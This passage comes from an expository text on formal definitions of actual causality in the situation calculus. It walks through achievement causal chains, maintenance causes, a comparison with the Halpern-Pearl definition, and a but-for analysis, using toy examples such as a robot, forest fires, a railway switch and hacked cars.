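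### How D came to be broken

The primary cause is seldom the whole story. The quenching and the picking up of D also mattered, and Batusov and Soutchanski find them by applying the achievement condition again to a new outcome. Once α is the primary cause, they ask what made it true that α was possible and would have this effect. The new causal setting is

⟨T, σ′, ρ[φ, α] ∧ Π(α)⟩

The narrative is now σ′, the part before α. The formula ρ[φ, α] is the regression of the outcome through α, and Π(α) is the right-hand side of α's precondition axiom. Any cause in the new setting is also a cause in the original one. We repeat the step until we reach a formula with no primary cause. All the actions found, with their time-stamps, form the *achievement causal chain*.

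One example is the narrative pickup(D), pickup(C), quench(D), drop(D), with time-stamps 0 to 3, and the outcome Broken(D). D is whole until the last action, so drop(D) is the primary cause.

To find what lies behind it, we regress the outcome through drop(D), which gives Fragile(D) ∨ Broken(D), and add the precondition of the drop, Holding(D). The new outcome is

φ₁ = (Fragile(D) ∨ Broken(D)) ∧ Holding(D)

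The remaining narrative is pickup(D), pickup(C), quench(D). After the two pickups the robot holds D, but φ₁ is false because D is still sturdy and whole. Quenching D makes φ₁ true, so quench(D) is the next cause, and it brought about the context condition of the drop.

Now we regress φ₁ through quench(D). Quenching makes D fragile whatever came before, so the part in brackets becomes true and drops out. Holding(D) is unchanged, because quenching affects nobody's grip. The precondition of quench(D) is also Holding(D), so the two conditions merge:

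φ₂ = Holding(D)

The remaining narrative is pickup(D), pickup(C). The robot holds D from time-stamp 0 onwards, so pickup(D) is the next cause. It made the preconditions of both the quenching and the drop true. Regressing Holding(D) through pickup(D) gives "true", and the precondition of a pickup is also "true", so there are no further causes to find.

The table shows the truth value of each formula throughout the narrative. In every row except the last, the cause is the action at which the formula becomes true and stays true.

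| Formula | S₀ | after pickup(D) | after pickup(C) | after quench(D) | after drop(D) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken(D) | false | false | false | false | true | drop(D) |
| φ₁ | false | false | false | true | | quench(D) |
| φ₂ | false | true | true | | | pickup(D) |
| true | true | | | | | none |

Picking up C changes none of these formulas, so it is not a cause. The but-for test gives the same results for this narrative if we skip actions that have become impossible.

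If we had regressed the outcome without adding the precondition Holding(D), the formula after the quenching step would have been "true", and the search would have stopped before it reached pickup(D). *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2019) describes preconditions as a separate causal pathway that previous work had ignored.

*Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) gives a longer example, in which the chain handles several conditions that different actions brought about. A driverless car drives from intersection I to J and turns there. A hacker then corrupts its collision-avoidance system. The car drives on to K and turns again, which damages it because its system is corrupted. The turn at K is the primary cause. Just before that turn, the car had to be at K, and either its system had to be corrupted or the car had to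 be damaged already. The drive to K completed this combination, so it comes next in the chain. Regressing through that drive replaces "at K" with "at J", and the hack completed the new combination. The drive from I is the last action added to the chain, because it put the car at J. The turn at J is not in the chain, although it is the same kind of action as the turn that did the damage.

The chain is correct, but the definition does not rank the actions in it. The hack and the drive from I to J are both included, though an investigator would want to know about the hack and would not care much about the drive.

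Khan and Soutchanski (2018), in *Diagnosis as Computing Causal Chains from Event Traces*, prove that each causal setting has only one achievement causal chain. They also prove that if we perform only the chain's actions, in their original order, each action is possible and the outcome holds at the end. This is because each formula in the construction guarantees that the next action in the chain is possible and will make the next formula true, so we can leave out the actions in between. In the robot's room, for example, the sequence pickup(D), quench(D), drop(D) breaks D without C.

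### Outcomes with no cause

Batusov and Soutchanski give three reasons why an outcome may have no achievement cause. An outcome that is false at the end of the narrative has no cause because nothing achieved it. (Khan and Soutchanski rule this case out by requiring the outcome to hold at the end.) A tautology such as "D is broken or D is not broken" has no cause because nothing could have made it false. An outcome that is not a tautology may also be true throughout the narrative, like "C is fragile" in the robot's room. Batusov and Soutchanski attribute such an outcome to "an unknowable cause masked by the initial situation". For example, someone may have quenched C before the record begins.

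An outcome that is true at the start can still have a cause if it becomes false and then true again. For example, the robot's hand is empty in S₀. Picking up D makes "the hand is empty" false, and dropping D makes it true again, so the drop is the primary cause.

A chain can end for the same three reasons. If the robot picks up C and drops it, the chain contains the drop and then the pickup. The next formula is Fragile(C) ∨ Broken(C), and the search stops there because C was already fragile in S₀, so the formula has been true since then.

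The definition can also miss causes when the axioms leave a fact undecided. Suppose they don't settle whether D was fragile at first, and the robot picks D up, quenches it and drops it. The drop is still the primary cause, since D was certainly whole before it. Let φ₁ be "D is fragile or broken, and the robot holds it". The quenching achieved φ₁ if D was sturdy at first, and the pickup did if D was already fragile. The achievement condition requires the axioms to entail that φ₁ was false before the action and true after it, and they don't entail this for either action. The chain therefore stops at the drop and omits pickup(D), even though that action is a cause in both cases. A later version, stated inside the logic itself, avoids this by applying the definition to each possibility separately.

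### Outcomes about some object or every object

Outcomes can contain the quantifiers "some" (∃) and "every" (∀), which structural models lack. Khan and Soutchanski illustrate this with the dining philosophers, a standard computer science puzzle. Three philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. They stop thinking when they pick up a fork. If each picks up the fork on the same side, nobody can eat, and the outcome is that every philosopher is waiting. The third pickup is the primary cause because it completes the deadlock. Regression then leads back to the second and first pickups, so all three are causes. Each also passes the but-for test, since a philosopher who had not picked up a fork would still be thinking.

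"Some" is harder to get right. Batusov and Soutchanski imagine an endless supply of blocks B1, B2, B3 and so on, all on the table at first. Someone moves B1 onto B2 and then moves B1 from there onto B3. The outcome is that B1 is on something:

∃x On(B1, x, s)

The outcome became true when B1 was moved onto B2 and stayed true, so move(B1, B2) is the primary cause. Batusov and Soutchanski regard move(B1, B3) as preempted and do not count it as a cause. They use the example to show that the definition can handle an outcome of this form, and it does, even though B1 could have been on any of infinitely many blocks.

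It is unclear whether the verdict is right. At the end of the narrative, B1 is on B3, so citing the move onto B2 is an odd way to explain why B1 is on something and not on the table. The but-for test doesn't help, because both moves fail it. Without the move onto B2, the later move would have put B1 on B3 anyway, and without the move onto B3, B1 would have stayed on B2.

The oddity is clearer for On(B1, B3), whose primary cause is move(B1, B3). The preconditions of that move, that both blocks were clear, were true from the start, so the causal chain contains no other action. B1 is on something only because it is on B3, yet "B1 is on B3" and "B1 is on something" have no causes in common. The achievement condition depends on when the outcome last became true, not on which fact makes it true now. When an outcome is stated with "some", that fact can change while the outcome stays true.

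Which action counts as the primary cause also depends on how finely the theory divides up the actions. Here, move is a single step, so B1 is never between blocks. If we replaced it with separate actions for lifting a block and putting it down, B1 would be on nothing while in the air. The outcome would become false and then true again, and putting B1 on B3 would be the primary cause. Batusov and Soutchanski criticise structural models because the results depend on the model chosen, but their own definition has the same problem to some extent.

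### Protecting an outcome that already holds

In a longer version of the two-pickup narrative, the robot picks up C, picks up D and then drops C. The outcome is still that it holds at least one of them. That became true with pickup(C) and stayed true, so the achievement causal chain consists of pickup(C) alone. But because the robot later drops C, it would end up holding nothing without pickup(D). The chain therefore omits pickup(D), which passes the but-for test, and includes pickup(C), which fails it.

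As Khan and Soutchanski point out in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, this is not surprising, because the definition doesn't look for causes counterfactually. Batusov and Soutchanski had already dealt with part of the problem in a 2017 paper by adding *maintenance causes*, which protect an outcome once it has been achieved. Their 2019 presentation sets out the definitions.

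A maintenance cause always belongs with a *threat*. An action τ in the narrative is a threat to the outcome φ if two things hold:

- φ is true just before τ and remains true to the end of the narrative.
- There is some executable situation, not necessarily in the narrative, in which φ is true, τ is possible, and performing τ makes φ false.

The action τ could have made the outcome φ false but didn't. To find out why, we regress φ through τ and look for the achievement cause of the regressed formula in the part of the narrative before τ. The action we find is a maintenance cause.

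In the extended narrative, drop(C) is a threat, because it would have left the robot holding nothing if C had been the only object in its hand. Regressing "the robot holds C or D" through drop(C) gives Holding(D). The action pickup(D) achieved Holding(D), so it is a maintenance cause. We do not add the precondition of the threat this time, because what made it possible to drop C does not explain why dropping it did no harm.

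Batusov and Soutchanski's example uses electrical signals. The action hi(x) makes signal x high and lo(x) makes it low. All the signals start low, the narrative is hi(c₁), hi(c₂), hi(c₃), lo(c₁), and the outcome is that at least two signals are high. hi(c₂) achieved the outcome and lo(c₁) threatened it. Regressing the outcome through lo(c₁) gives "at least two signals other than c₁ are high", which hi(c₃) achieved. So hi(c₃) is a maintenance cause, although the outcome already held when that action occurred.

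The two kinds of cause can combine. An action also matters if it secured a condition for a maintenance cause or neutralised a threat to such a condition. The full definition therefore builds a family of causal settings. It starts with the original setting, adds the setting behind every primary cause and every threat, and repeats this for each new setting until there is nothing more to add. An *actual cause* is the primary cause of any setting in the family.

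One of their examples requires two threats in a row. A memory circuit has an output Q, a data signal d and two enabling signals, e₁ and e₂. The circuit is enabled when either enabling signal is high. At each tick of the clock, an enabled circuit copies d to Q, and a disabled circuit leaves Q as it was. The narrative has eleven actions:

clock on, hi(d), tick, hi(e₁), hi(e₂), tick, lo(e₁), lo(e₂), tick, lo(d), tick

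Q is high at the end. It became high at the tick with time-stamp 5, and the achievement causal chain includes that tick, hi(e₁), hi(d) and turning on the clock. The chain leaves out lo(e₂), at time-stamp 7, which disabled the circuit before the data signal went low. Without lo(e₂), the final tick would have copied the low signal to Q.

The full definition finds lo(e₂) in two steps. The final tick is a threat to Q. Regressing "Q is high" through the tick gives the condition that either the circuit is enabled and d is high, or the circuit is disabled and Q is high. This condition has held since hi(e₁), so its primary cause is an action we had already found. However, lo(d) was a threat to the condition, because it would have made the condition false if the circuit had been enabled. Regressing the condition through lo(d) leaves "the circuit is disabled and Q is high", which lo(e₂) achieved.

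Maintenance causes substantially improve the definition, but they do not help with B1. Moving B1 from B2 to B3 does not threaten "B1 is on something", because putting B1 on B3 always leaves it on something. There is no threat to neutralise, so move(B1, B3) still has no causal role. Maintenance causes also do not remove any cause that fails the but-for test. For example, in the extended narrative of the robot's pickups, pickup(C) is still a cause of the robot holding at least one object.

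The notion of a threat also reintroduces a hypothetical, which the achievement condition didn't need. But the tree of situations is enough to determine whether there is any executable situation in which the action destroys the outcome, and we don't have to decide which situation *would* have come about.

Most later work left maintenance causes aside. Khan and Soutchanski, for instance, describe them in their 2018 and 2019 papers but consider only achievement causes, for simplicity.

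### Computing the chain by regression

To compute an achievement causal chain, we start at the end of the narrative and step back until the outcome is false. The last action we stepped back over is the primary cause. We then replace the outcome with the new formula and continue stepping back from the same place. For a narrative of n actions, this takes at most 2n + 1 checks of whether a formula is true at a given stage, and the example of the broken D took eight.

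Each check tests whether the axioms entail that a formula holds after a certain sequence of actions. Reiter proved that once the formula is regressed to S₀, the check does not need the general axioms about the tree of situations. One of those axioms belongs to second-order logic, which quantifies over properties as well as objects and has no complete proof method. Without it, ordinary first-order theorem proving is enough if the initial facts are in first-order logic.

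That does not guarantee an answer, since no procedure can decide every question in first-order logic, but the checks are decidable when the number of objects is finite. Batusov and Soutchanski also cite Reiter's argument that regression adds at most linear overhead when the effects of actions are unconditional, or when their context conditions do not change from one situation to another. The formulas for the robot's room stayed short even though it meets neither condition. Whether a drop breaks D depends on D's fragility, which quenching can change.

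Maintenance causes are harder to compute. To decide whether an action is a threat, we have to know whether there is an executable situation in which it would destroy the outcome, and that situation may lie anywhere in the tree. This is a planning problem, since we have to find a sequence of actions that leads to a situation of a given kind. Liu and Belle note that planning in the situation calculus is undecidable in general. It is easy in the robot's room, where two objects and three fluents allow at most 64 combinations of facts, and a program could check them all.

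## Comparing verdicts with the Halpern-Pearl definition, 2018 to 2020

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition applies to a set of equations, while the achievement condition applies to a record of actions, so Batusov and Soutchanski translated structural models into basic action theories to compare the verdicts. They present a theorem that the two definitions agree on the translated models, but one direction of it is false. They also argue that some old disputes about causes disappear if we describe the story with actions from the start, but at least one of these disputes returns when we describe the actions differently.

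### Calculations as actions

In the translated theory, the actions are steps in solving the equations. The fluent Value(x, v, s) means that variable x has the value v in situation s. In S₀, the outside setting fixes the values of the outside variables, and the inside variables have no values yet. Two actions supply the missing values. The action get(x, v) gives x the value v computed from its equation, while set(x, v) gives x the value v regardless of its equation.

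- Poss(set(x, v), s) ↔ x is an inside variable without a value in s, and v is one of its possible values
- Poss(get(x, v), s) ↔ x is an inside variable without a value in s, and the values known in s settle x at v
- Value(x, v, do(a, s)) ↔ a = get(x, v) ∨ a = set(x, v) ∨ Value(x, v, s)

The known values *settle* x at v if the equation for x gives v whatever values the unknown variables take. We therefore don't always need every input. If Fire = Match ∨ Lightning, then Match = 1 settles Fire at 1 before we compute Lightning. If Fire = Match ∧ Lightning, then Match = 1 doesn't settle Fire, and we need Lightning too.

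A narrative is complete when no further action is possible, and by then every inside variable has a value. A complete narrative that contains only get actions is a *permitted order* for working out what actually happened. Adding set actions represents interventions. Batusov and Soutchanski's first theorem states that [Y ← y]φ is true in the structural model if and only if φ is true at the end of every complete narrative whose set actions are exactly those of the intervention. Their construction avoids the contradiction they found in Hopkins and Pearl's scheme, where a forced action could put two blocks on top of the same block, because set actions must always satisfy their precondition and no variable can receive two values.

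A permitted order is an order of calculation and need not match the order of events. For example, we may compute the fire before the lightning, even though the lightning struck first.

### The theorem and the two forest fires

The main theorem compares the modified definition with the achievement causal chain. For an outcome φ and a variable X whose actual value is x:

1. X = x is by itself a cause of φ if and only if get(X, x) is in the chain of every permitted order.
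2. X = x is part of a cause of φ if and only if get(X, x) is in the chain of at least one permitted order.

Batusov and Soutchanski sketch a proof of the claim about single causes and describe the proof for parts of causes as "similar but more involved".

Halpern and Pearl's forest fire examples illustrate the theorem. An arsonist drops a match in a dry forest, and lightning strikes a tree. In one version the forest burns only if both happen, so Fire = Match ∧ Lightning. We have to compute Match and Lightning before Fire, but we can compute them in either order, so there are two permitted orders. Suppose we compute Match first. The primary cause of Fire = 1 is get(Fire, 1). Its precondition, that the known values settle Fire at 1, became true when we computed Lightning. Regressing that condition through get(Lightning, 1) leaves a condition that became true when we computed Match. All three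 actions are therefore in the chain, as they are in the other order. The match and the lightning are both causes, and the modified definition agrees because each passes the but-for test.

In the other version, either event is enough, so Fire = Match ∨ Lightning. We can now compute Fire as soon as we know one of the two, which gives four permitted orders:

| Order of calculation | Actions in the chain of Fire = 1 |
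|---|---|
| Match, Lightning, Fire | Match, Fire |
| Lightning, Match, Fire | Lightning, Fire |
| Match, Fire, Lightning | Match, Fire |
| Lightning, Fire, Match | Lightning, Fire |

Match and Lightning each appear in two of the four chains. By the theorem, each is part of a cause but not a cause by itself. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the cause is the conjunction of the two.

The theorem also gives the right result for the election that A wins by 17 votes to 2. A's victory is settled once we have counted ten votes for A, so the chain contains only the first ten of A's votes. Each of the 17 is among the first ten in some orders, so each is part of a cause. B's two votes are never in the chain.

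Halpern describes a way to make both the match and the lightning full causes in the second version. We add variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", and let the forest burn if any of them is 1. If we hold "lightning only" and "match only" at 0 and remove the lightning, the forest does not burn. In the translation, we can no longer determine Fire until we have computed "both", which requires Match and Lightning, so every chain includes Match and Lightning.

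Batusov and Soutchanski also write the fires directly as action theories, in which the order of the actions is the order of events. They treat the outbreak of fire as a natural action, which must occur as soon as it is possible. When either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the causal chain contains the outbreak and whichever of the two came first. They concede that leaving out the other event "may seem like a limitation", but reply that if the story doesn't give the order, we can consider every narrative that fits it and so find both events. If the story does say that the match fell first, we can dismiss the lightning without holding anything fixed. This is convincing if the forest was already burning when the lightning struck. If the two happened at the same moment, the basic calculus still has to put one of them first, so the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice.

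### Where the theorem fails

For outcomes such as Fire = 1, we can confirm one direction of the claim about single causes, that a single-variable cause must be in the chain of every permitted order. The actions in a chain are enough to bring about the outcome without the rest of the narrative. Suppose get(X, x) is not in the chain of some permitted order. If we change X and hold any other variables at their actual values, every variable in the chain still gets its actual value, so the outcome still holds and X = x is not a cause by itself.

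The converse is false. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) discusses a case from Hitchcock in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling closer, dodges it and survives. We can write it with three equations:

- Boulder = 1
- Dodge = Boulder
- Survive = ¬Boulder ∨ Dodge

The only permitted order is Boulder, Dodge, Survive. The primary cause of Survive = 1 is get(Survive, 1). Boulder = 1 alone does not determine Survive, since the hiker might not have dodged, so get(Dodge, 1) is the next cause. The action get(Boulder, 1) made the precondition of get(Dodge, 1) true. It is therefore in the chain of every permitted order, and by the theorem the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

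The modified definition, however, does not count the boulder as a cause, because the hiker survives without it whether or not we hold Dodge at 1. The boulder is not part of a larger cause either, because dodging passes the but-for test by itself and AC3 therefore rules out any larger cause that includes dodging. The theorem therefore also fails for parts of causes.

The two definitions disagree because the chain is transitive by construction. It includes whatever made the dodge possible, even if the same event also created the danger. The modified definition is not transitive, and most people would say that the boulder caused the dodge and the dodge saved the hiker, but that the boulder did not save the hiker. The proof sketch changes an earlier value so that a later step in the chain no longer follows, and assumes that the outcome will then not occur. That assumption is false here, since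 without the boulder the hiker does not dodge but still survives, because nothing endangers them.

Negative outcomes raise a smaller problem. "Fire is not 0" is true in S₀ because Fire has no value there, so no action ever achieves it. Rewriting the outcome as Fire = 1 fixes this.

### Whose stone arrived first

The theorem and the modified definition agree on the two-stones story. The translated model permits ten orders. Suzy's throw is in the chain for every order, and Billy's is in none of the chains, because only Suzy's hit can settle that the bottle shatters.

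Khan and Soutchanski write the story directly as an action theory, with separate actions for throwing a stone and for the stone's hitting the bottle. For each person p:

- Poss(throw(p), s) ↔ true
- Poss(hit(p), s) ↔ Thrown(p, s)
- Thrown(p, do(a, s)) ↔ a = throw(p) ∨ Thrown(p, s)
- Broken(do(a, s)) ↔ ∃p (a = hit(p)) ∨ Broken(s)

At first the bottle is intact and nobody has thrown. Khan and Soutchanski compare three narratives:

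| Narrative | Causes of the breakage, with time-stamps |
|---|---|
| throw(Suzy), throw(Billy), hit(Suzy), hit(Billy) | throw(Suzy) at 0, hit(Suzy) at 2 |
| throw(Billy), throw(Suzy), hit(Suzy), hit(Billy) | throw(Suzy) at 1, hit(Suzy) at 2 |
| throw(Billy), throw(Suzy), hit(Billy), hit(Suzy) | throw(Billy) at 0, hit(Billy) at 2 |

The earlier hit breaks the bottle, so it is the primary cause. Regressing "broken" through that hit gives "true", and the hit's precondition is that the same person has thrown, so the causal chain leads back to that person's throw. The verdict depends on which hit comes first, regardless of who threw first.

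The axioms are the same for all three narratives, so they don't favour Suzy, whereas the structural model's equation for BH does. Halpern notes that the model could instead let the exogenous variables determine whose stone arrives first.

The action theory needs the hits, just as the structural model needs SH and BH. If a single throw action broke the bottle at once, then in the narrative where Billy throws first but Suzy's stone arrives first, the bottle would break at Billy's throw and Billy would get the blame. Neither definition can give the right verdict from a record that lists only the throws.

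### The poisoned coffee and the railway switch

Batusov and Soutchanski rely mainly on a pair of stories to show that action theories resolve old disputes. In one, an assassin poisons the coffee, and a backup is ready to do it if the assassin doesn't. In the other, from Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Beckers and Vennekens had pointed out that the two stories have the same structure in a causal model. In both, an event leads to the outcome by one route, and without that event the outcome would have come about by another. But people tend to call the poisoning a cause of the death, while they tend not to call the flip a cause of the arrival.

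For the coffee, the theory has three actions (assassin, backup and drink) and two fluents. Either poisoner's action makes the coffee poisonous, and drinking it while it is poisonous kills the victim. The narrative is assassin, drink. Drinking is the primary cause of the death, and regression leads back to "the coffee is poisoned", which the assassin achieved. Both actions are causes. The backup never acted, so there is no backup action in the narrative to consider. (The theory lets the victim drink only if the coffee is poisoned, which is odd, but the verdict is the same without that precondition.)

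Batusov and Soutchanski are inconsistent about who disagrees with them here. In their 2018 paper, they write that Beckers and Vennekens do not believe the assassin's act was a cause, but in their 2019 presentation they credit the same two researchers with the intuition that it was.

The railway theory has four actions: flip, fork1 (the train passes the first junction), fork2 (it passes the second) and arrive. At fork1, the train goes onto the left track if the switch is engaged and onto the right track if it isn't. The narrative is flip, fork1, fork2, arrive, and the outcome is that the train has arrived. The chain runs backwards as follows:

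1. The action arrive is the primary cause. It requires the train to be past the second junction.
2. The action fork2 achieved that. It requires the train to be on the left or the right track.
3. The action fork1 achieved that. Regressing "left or right" through fork1 gives a formula that is true whether or not the switch is engaged. What remains is the precondition that the train is approaching the first junction, which was true from the start.

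The search stops there, so the flip is not a cause. According to Batusov and Soutchanski, the stories differ because the coffee story involves two competing actions, whereas the railway story involves an action and its absence.

They then compare this verdict with a structural model:

- Switch = 1
- Left = Switch
- Right = ¬Switch
- Arrived = Left ∨ Right

The modified definition counts the switch as a cause in this model, because if we hold Right at 0 and set Switch to 0, the train does not arrive. The model has the same equations as Lee and Bareinboim's electrical switch, which the definition also counts as a cause. Batusov and Soutchanski, citing Halpern's 2016 book, say that the definition does not count the switch as a cause here, and that the translated model gives the same conclusion.

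The mistake may come from mixing up different models of the story. In the 2015 paper, Halpern discusses three:

| Variables other than the flip and the arrival | Verdict on the flip under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| One variable for which track the train takes | Not a cause |
| Two variables for whether each track is blocked | Not a cause |
| Two variables for whether the train went left and whether it went right | A cause, unless we also rank courses of events by how normal they are |

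If the model has one variable for the track, the train arrives on either track, so nothing we hold fixed can stop it. If the model has variables for whether each track is blocked, we must keep both tracks clear, as they actually are, when we test the flip alone. The flip is still part of a cause in that model, because the train would not have arrived if the engineer had not flipped the switch *and* the other track had been blocked, and neither change is enough by itself. Batusov and Soutchanski use the model in the last row, which comes from Hall.

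Their claim about the translation is wrong too. The translated model has three permitted orders:

- Switch, Left, Right, Arrived
- Switch, Right, Left, Arrived
- Switch, Left, Arrived, Right

In each of them, Left = 1 settles Arrived and Switch = 1 settles Left, so get(Switch, 1) is in all three chains. As the theorem predicts, the two definitions agree about this model. Given the same four equations, both make the switch a cause, a verdict that most people reject. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that the achievement chain handles switches better than the modified definition.

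The intuitive verdict depends on Batusov and Soutchanski's hand-written theory, particularly its use of one action, fork1, for both tracks. Suppose we replace fork1 with two actions, left and right. Both require the train to be approaching the junction, but left also requires the switch to be engaged and right requires it not to be. The narrative becomes flip, left, fork2, arrive. Now left puts the train on one of the tracks, and the flip achieved part of left's precondition by engaging the switch, so the flip is a cause after all. The verdict changes even though the train still takes the left track exactly when the switch is engaged. Batusov and Soutchanski, however, expect their verdict to survive changes to the theory as long as the relation between the switch and the tracks stays the same.

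Neither theory is clearly wrong. The one with a single action suits someone who cares only that the train passed the junction, while the one with separate actions suits someone who cares how. Batusov and Soutchanski make a good case that writing a story as actions makes us state things that four equations leave out. But here, as when B1 was moved from block to block, the verdict depends on how finely the theory divides the actions.

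### Holding a variable fixed

Khan and Soutchanski have a more basic objection to the modified definition. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0. But Billy has thrown and Suzy's stone has not hit, so the equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH gives BH = 1. The test therefore relies on a case in which Billy's accurate stone fails to hit an intact bottle, which Khan and Soutchanski call physically impossible. They call the method "selective propagation", because the change to ST affects only some of the variables that depend on it. They cite Hall, who finds it unintuitive to analyse causes using worlds where the causal relations do not hold, and note that Halpern describes such interventions as "miraculous" in his book. In an action theory the axioms stay fixed, so this combination of values cannot occur.

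The reply is that holding BH fixed isolates the path that events actually took. Halpern observes that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point out that her stone hit it and his didn't. Hitchcock based a definition on this idea in 2001. Under his definition, we choose one path from the supposed cause to the outcome, hold every variable off that path at its actual value, and apply the but-for test. Suzy's path runs from ST through SH to BS. BH is off that path, so we hold it at 0. Billy's stone then can't break the bottle when we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, so the test measures only what her throw contributed.

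Halpern does not restrict the test to a single path, because a single-path test can miss obvious causes. Suppose B = A, C = A and D = B ∨ C, and all four variables are 1. If A were 0, D would be 0, so A passes the but-for test. But if we follow only the path through B, we have to hold C at 1, which keeps D at 1. The test fails along the path through C for the same reason. The modified definition lets us hold any set of variables fixed, including none, so it counts A as a cause.

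Every intervention breaks an equation, so breaking one cannot in itself be a decisive objection. Khan and Soutchanski write Suzy's throw as the equation ST = 1, and even the plain but-for test replaces it with ST = 0. It is harder to say which equations we may break. Holding Right at 0 isolates the left-hand track just as holding BH at 0 isolates Suzy's stone, yet it gives the wrong verdict about the switch. Halpern deals with the switch by ranking courses of events by how normal they are. A train that stays off a track when the switch is set to send it there is less normal than what actually happened, so we ignore that case. But Billy's stone failing to hit an intact bottle looks just as abnormal. If we ignored that case too, Suzy's throw would no longer count as a cause, because holding BH at 0 is the only way to show that it is one. The modeller therefore has to allow the case of the stone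 and exclude that of the train, and nothing in the equations justifies treating them differently.

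## Removing actions from the record: the but-for analysis of 2020

We can delete an action from the narrative and work out where the remaining actions lead, instead of holding variables fixed. Khan and Soutchanski tried this in 2020 to find out whether a but-for analysis could justify the achievement causal chain, which Batusov and Soutchanski had defined without one. They wanted such a justification for experimental reasons, citing a study by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues in which people's causal judgements changed a great deal when only the alternative to the actual events varied, and much less when only the way the outcome came about varied.

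The 2020 definition picks out the same causes as the 2018 one. However, the but-for reasoning behind it is weaker than it first appears, and two of the printed results fail on examples with three actions.

### Two ways to hack a car

Car C is at intersection I1. Hacker H1 waits at intersection I2 and can intercept the signal from the car's key fob, but only when the car is at the same intersection. Hacker H2 can attack from anywhere through the car's wireless connection, but only if its software lacks the latest security patches, which makes it *vulnerable*. The theory has six kinds of action:

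| Action | Possible if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| drive(c, i, j) | c is at i, and a street connects i to j | c is at j |
| keyHack(H1, c) | H1 and c are at the same intersection | c is hacked |
| teleHack(H2, c) | c is vulnerable | c is hacked |
| recover(c) | c is hacked | c is no longer hacked |
| installP(c) | c is not hacked | c is no longer vulnerable |
| eraseP(c) | c is hacked | c is vulnerable |

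At first every car is vulnerable and none is hacked. The narrative has seven actions, time-stamped 0 to 6. H2 carries out a teleHack (0). The driver recovers the car (1), installs the patches (2) and drives from I1 to I2 (3). H1 carries out a keyHack there (4). One of the hackers then erases the patches (5), and H2 carries out a second teleHack (6).

The outcome is that some car is hacked, ∃c hacked(c, s). The theory leaves the number of cars open, so a structural model could not express this outcome with a fixed list of variables.

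Under the 2018 definition, the primary cause is the keyHack at time-stamp 4. It required H1 and the car to be at the same intersection, and the drive action at time-stamp 3 put them there. The causal chain contains only these two actions. H2's first attack hacked the car, but the driver recovered it. H2's second attack came when the car was already hacked.

### Contributors and enduring producers

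Khan and Soutchanski reach the same verdict by a longer route. They begin with what an action could do in some situation or other, regardless of the narrative. An action α is a *direct possible contributor* to an outcome φ if there is a situation σ such that

executable(σ) ∧ Poss(α, σ) ∧ ¬φ(σ) ∧ φ(do(α, σ))

An action α is a direct possible contributor to an outcome in situation σ if α can occur in σ and would turn the outcome from false to true there. For example, keyHack(H1, C) and teleHack(H2, C) are direct possible contributors to "some car is hacked".

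Driving to I2 hacks nothing by itself, so it can contribute only as part of a chain. A chain consists of actions α₁, …, αₙ, the situations σ₁, …, σₙ in which they occur, and a formula for each action. The last formula, φₙ, is the outcome. Each earlier formula says that the next action is possible and will make the next formula true:

φₖ₋₁ ↔ Poss(αₖ) ∧ ρ[φₖ, αₖ]

Each action αₖ must turn its formula φₖ from false to true, and φₖ must then stay true until αₖ₊₁ occurs. Every action in such a chain is a *possible contributor*. Other actions may occur in between as long as they leave φₖ true. In the sequence drive(C, I1, I2), installP(C), keyHack(H1, C), for example, the drive is a possible contributor because it brings the car to H1 and installing patches afterwards does not move the car.

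An *actual contributor* is an action that belongs to such a chain within the narrative. The car's narrative contains two chains that we cannot extend further back: the teleHack at 0 by itself, and the drive at 3 followed by the keyHack at 4. The teleHack at 6 belongs to no chain because it did not turn the outcome from false to true.

An *enduring producer* is a chain in the narrative that we cannot extend further back and whose outcome lasts to the end. The recovery at 1 ended the effect of H2's first attack, so the only enduring producer consists of the drive and the keyHack. Khan and Soutchanski define an actual cause as an enduring producer and call each action in it part of the cause.

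They chose these steps to match three properties that, in their view, every actual cause must have. It must contribute to the outcome, no other action may have preempted it, and its effect must endure. H2's first attack did not endure, and H1 preempted the second. A proposition supports each property:

- **Contribution.** If we perform only the actions of an enduring producer, in order and starting from S₀, each is possible and the outcome holds at the end. No proper subsequence of them achieves this.
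- **No preemption.** A narrative never has two different enduring producers for the same outcome.
- **Endurance.** The outcome stays true from the last action of the producer to the end of the narrative.

Endurance is true by definition. The second proposition holds because an outcome has at most one primary cause, and regression then determines the rest of the chain. The first proposition is more substantive. It holds in the car example because H1 cannot reach the car unless someone drives it to I2, and driving it there is not enough to get it hacked.

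### Deleting an action and what relied on it

Nothing so far involves a but-for test. Khan and Soutchanski start with a deliberately naive one. They delete a single action and say that the outcome depends on it if the remaining narrative is not executable or no longer produces the outcome.

An action can pass the naive test merely because a later action depended on it, even if neither had anything to do with the outcome. In the car's narrative, deleting the teleHack at 0 makes the recovery at 1 impossible, because there is no hacked car to recover. The remaining narrative is then not executable, so the outcome counts as depending on that first attack, even though H1's later hack did not depend on it. The recovery also passes, since without it the car is still hacked at time-stamp 2 and nobody can install the patches.

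The improved test deletes an action along with any later actions that its deletion makes impossible. The outcome is *counterfactually dependent* on the action if the outcome is false after the remaining actions. Deleting the first teleHack makes the recovery impossible, so the test deletes both. The car is still hacked at the end of the remaining narrative, so the outcome does not depend on that attack.

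Deleting the drive removes more:

1. Without the drive, the car is still at I1, so the keyHack is impossible.
2. Without the keyHack, the car is not hacked, so nobody can erase its patches.
3. With its patches in place, the car is not vulnerable, so H2's second attack is impossible.

That leaves teleHack(H2, C), recover(C) and installP(C), after which no car is hacked. The outcome therefore depends on the drive.

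This resembles Hopkins and Pearl's rule of skipping any action that is impossible when its turn comes, which Liu and Belle also use in their definition. Khan and Soutchanski's formal definition differs slightly. Whenever an action joins the set to be removed, the definition takes *that action alone* out of the full narrative and adds to the set any actions that become impossible as a result.

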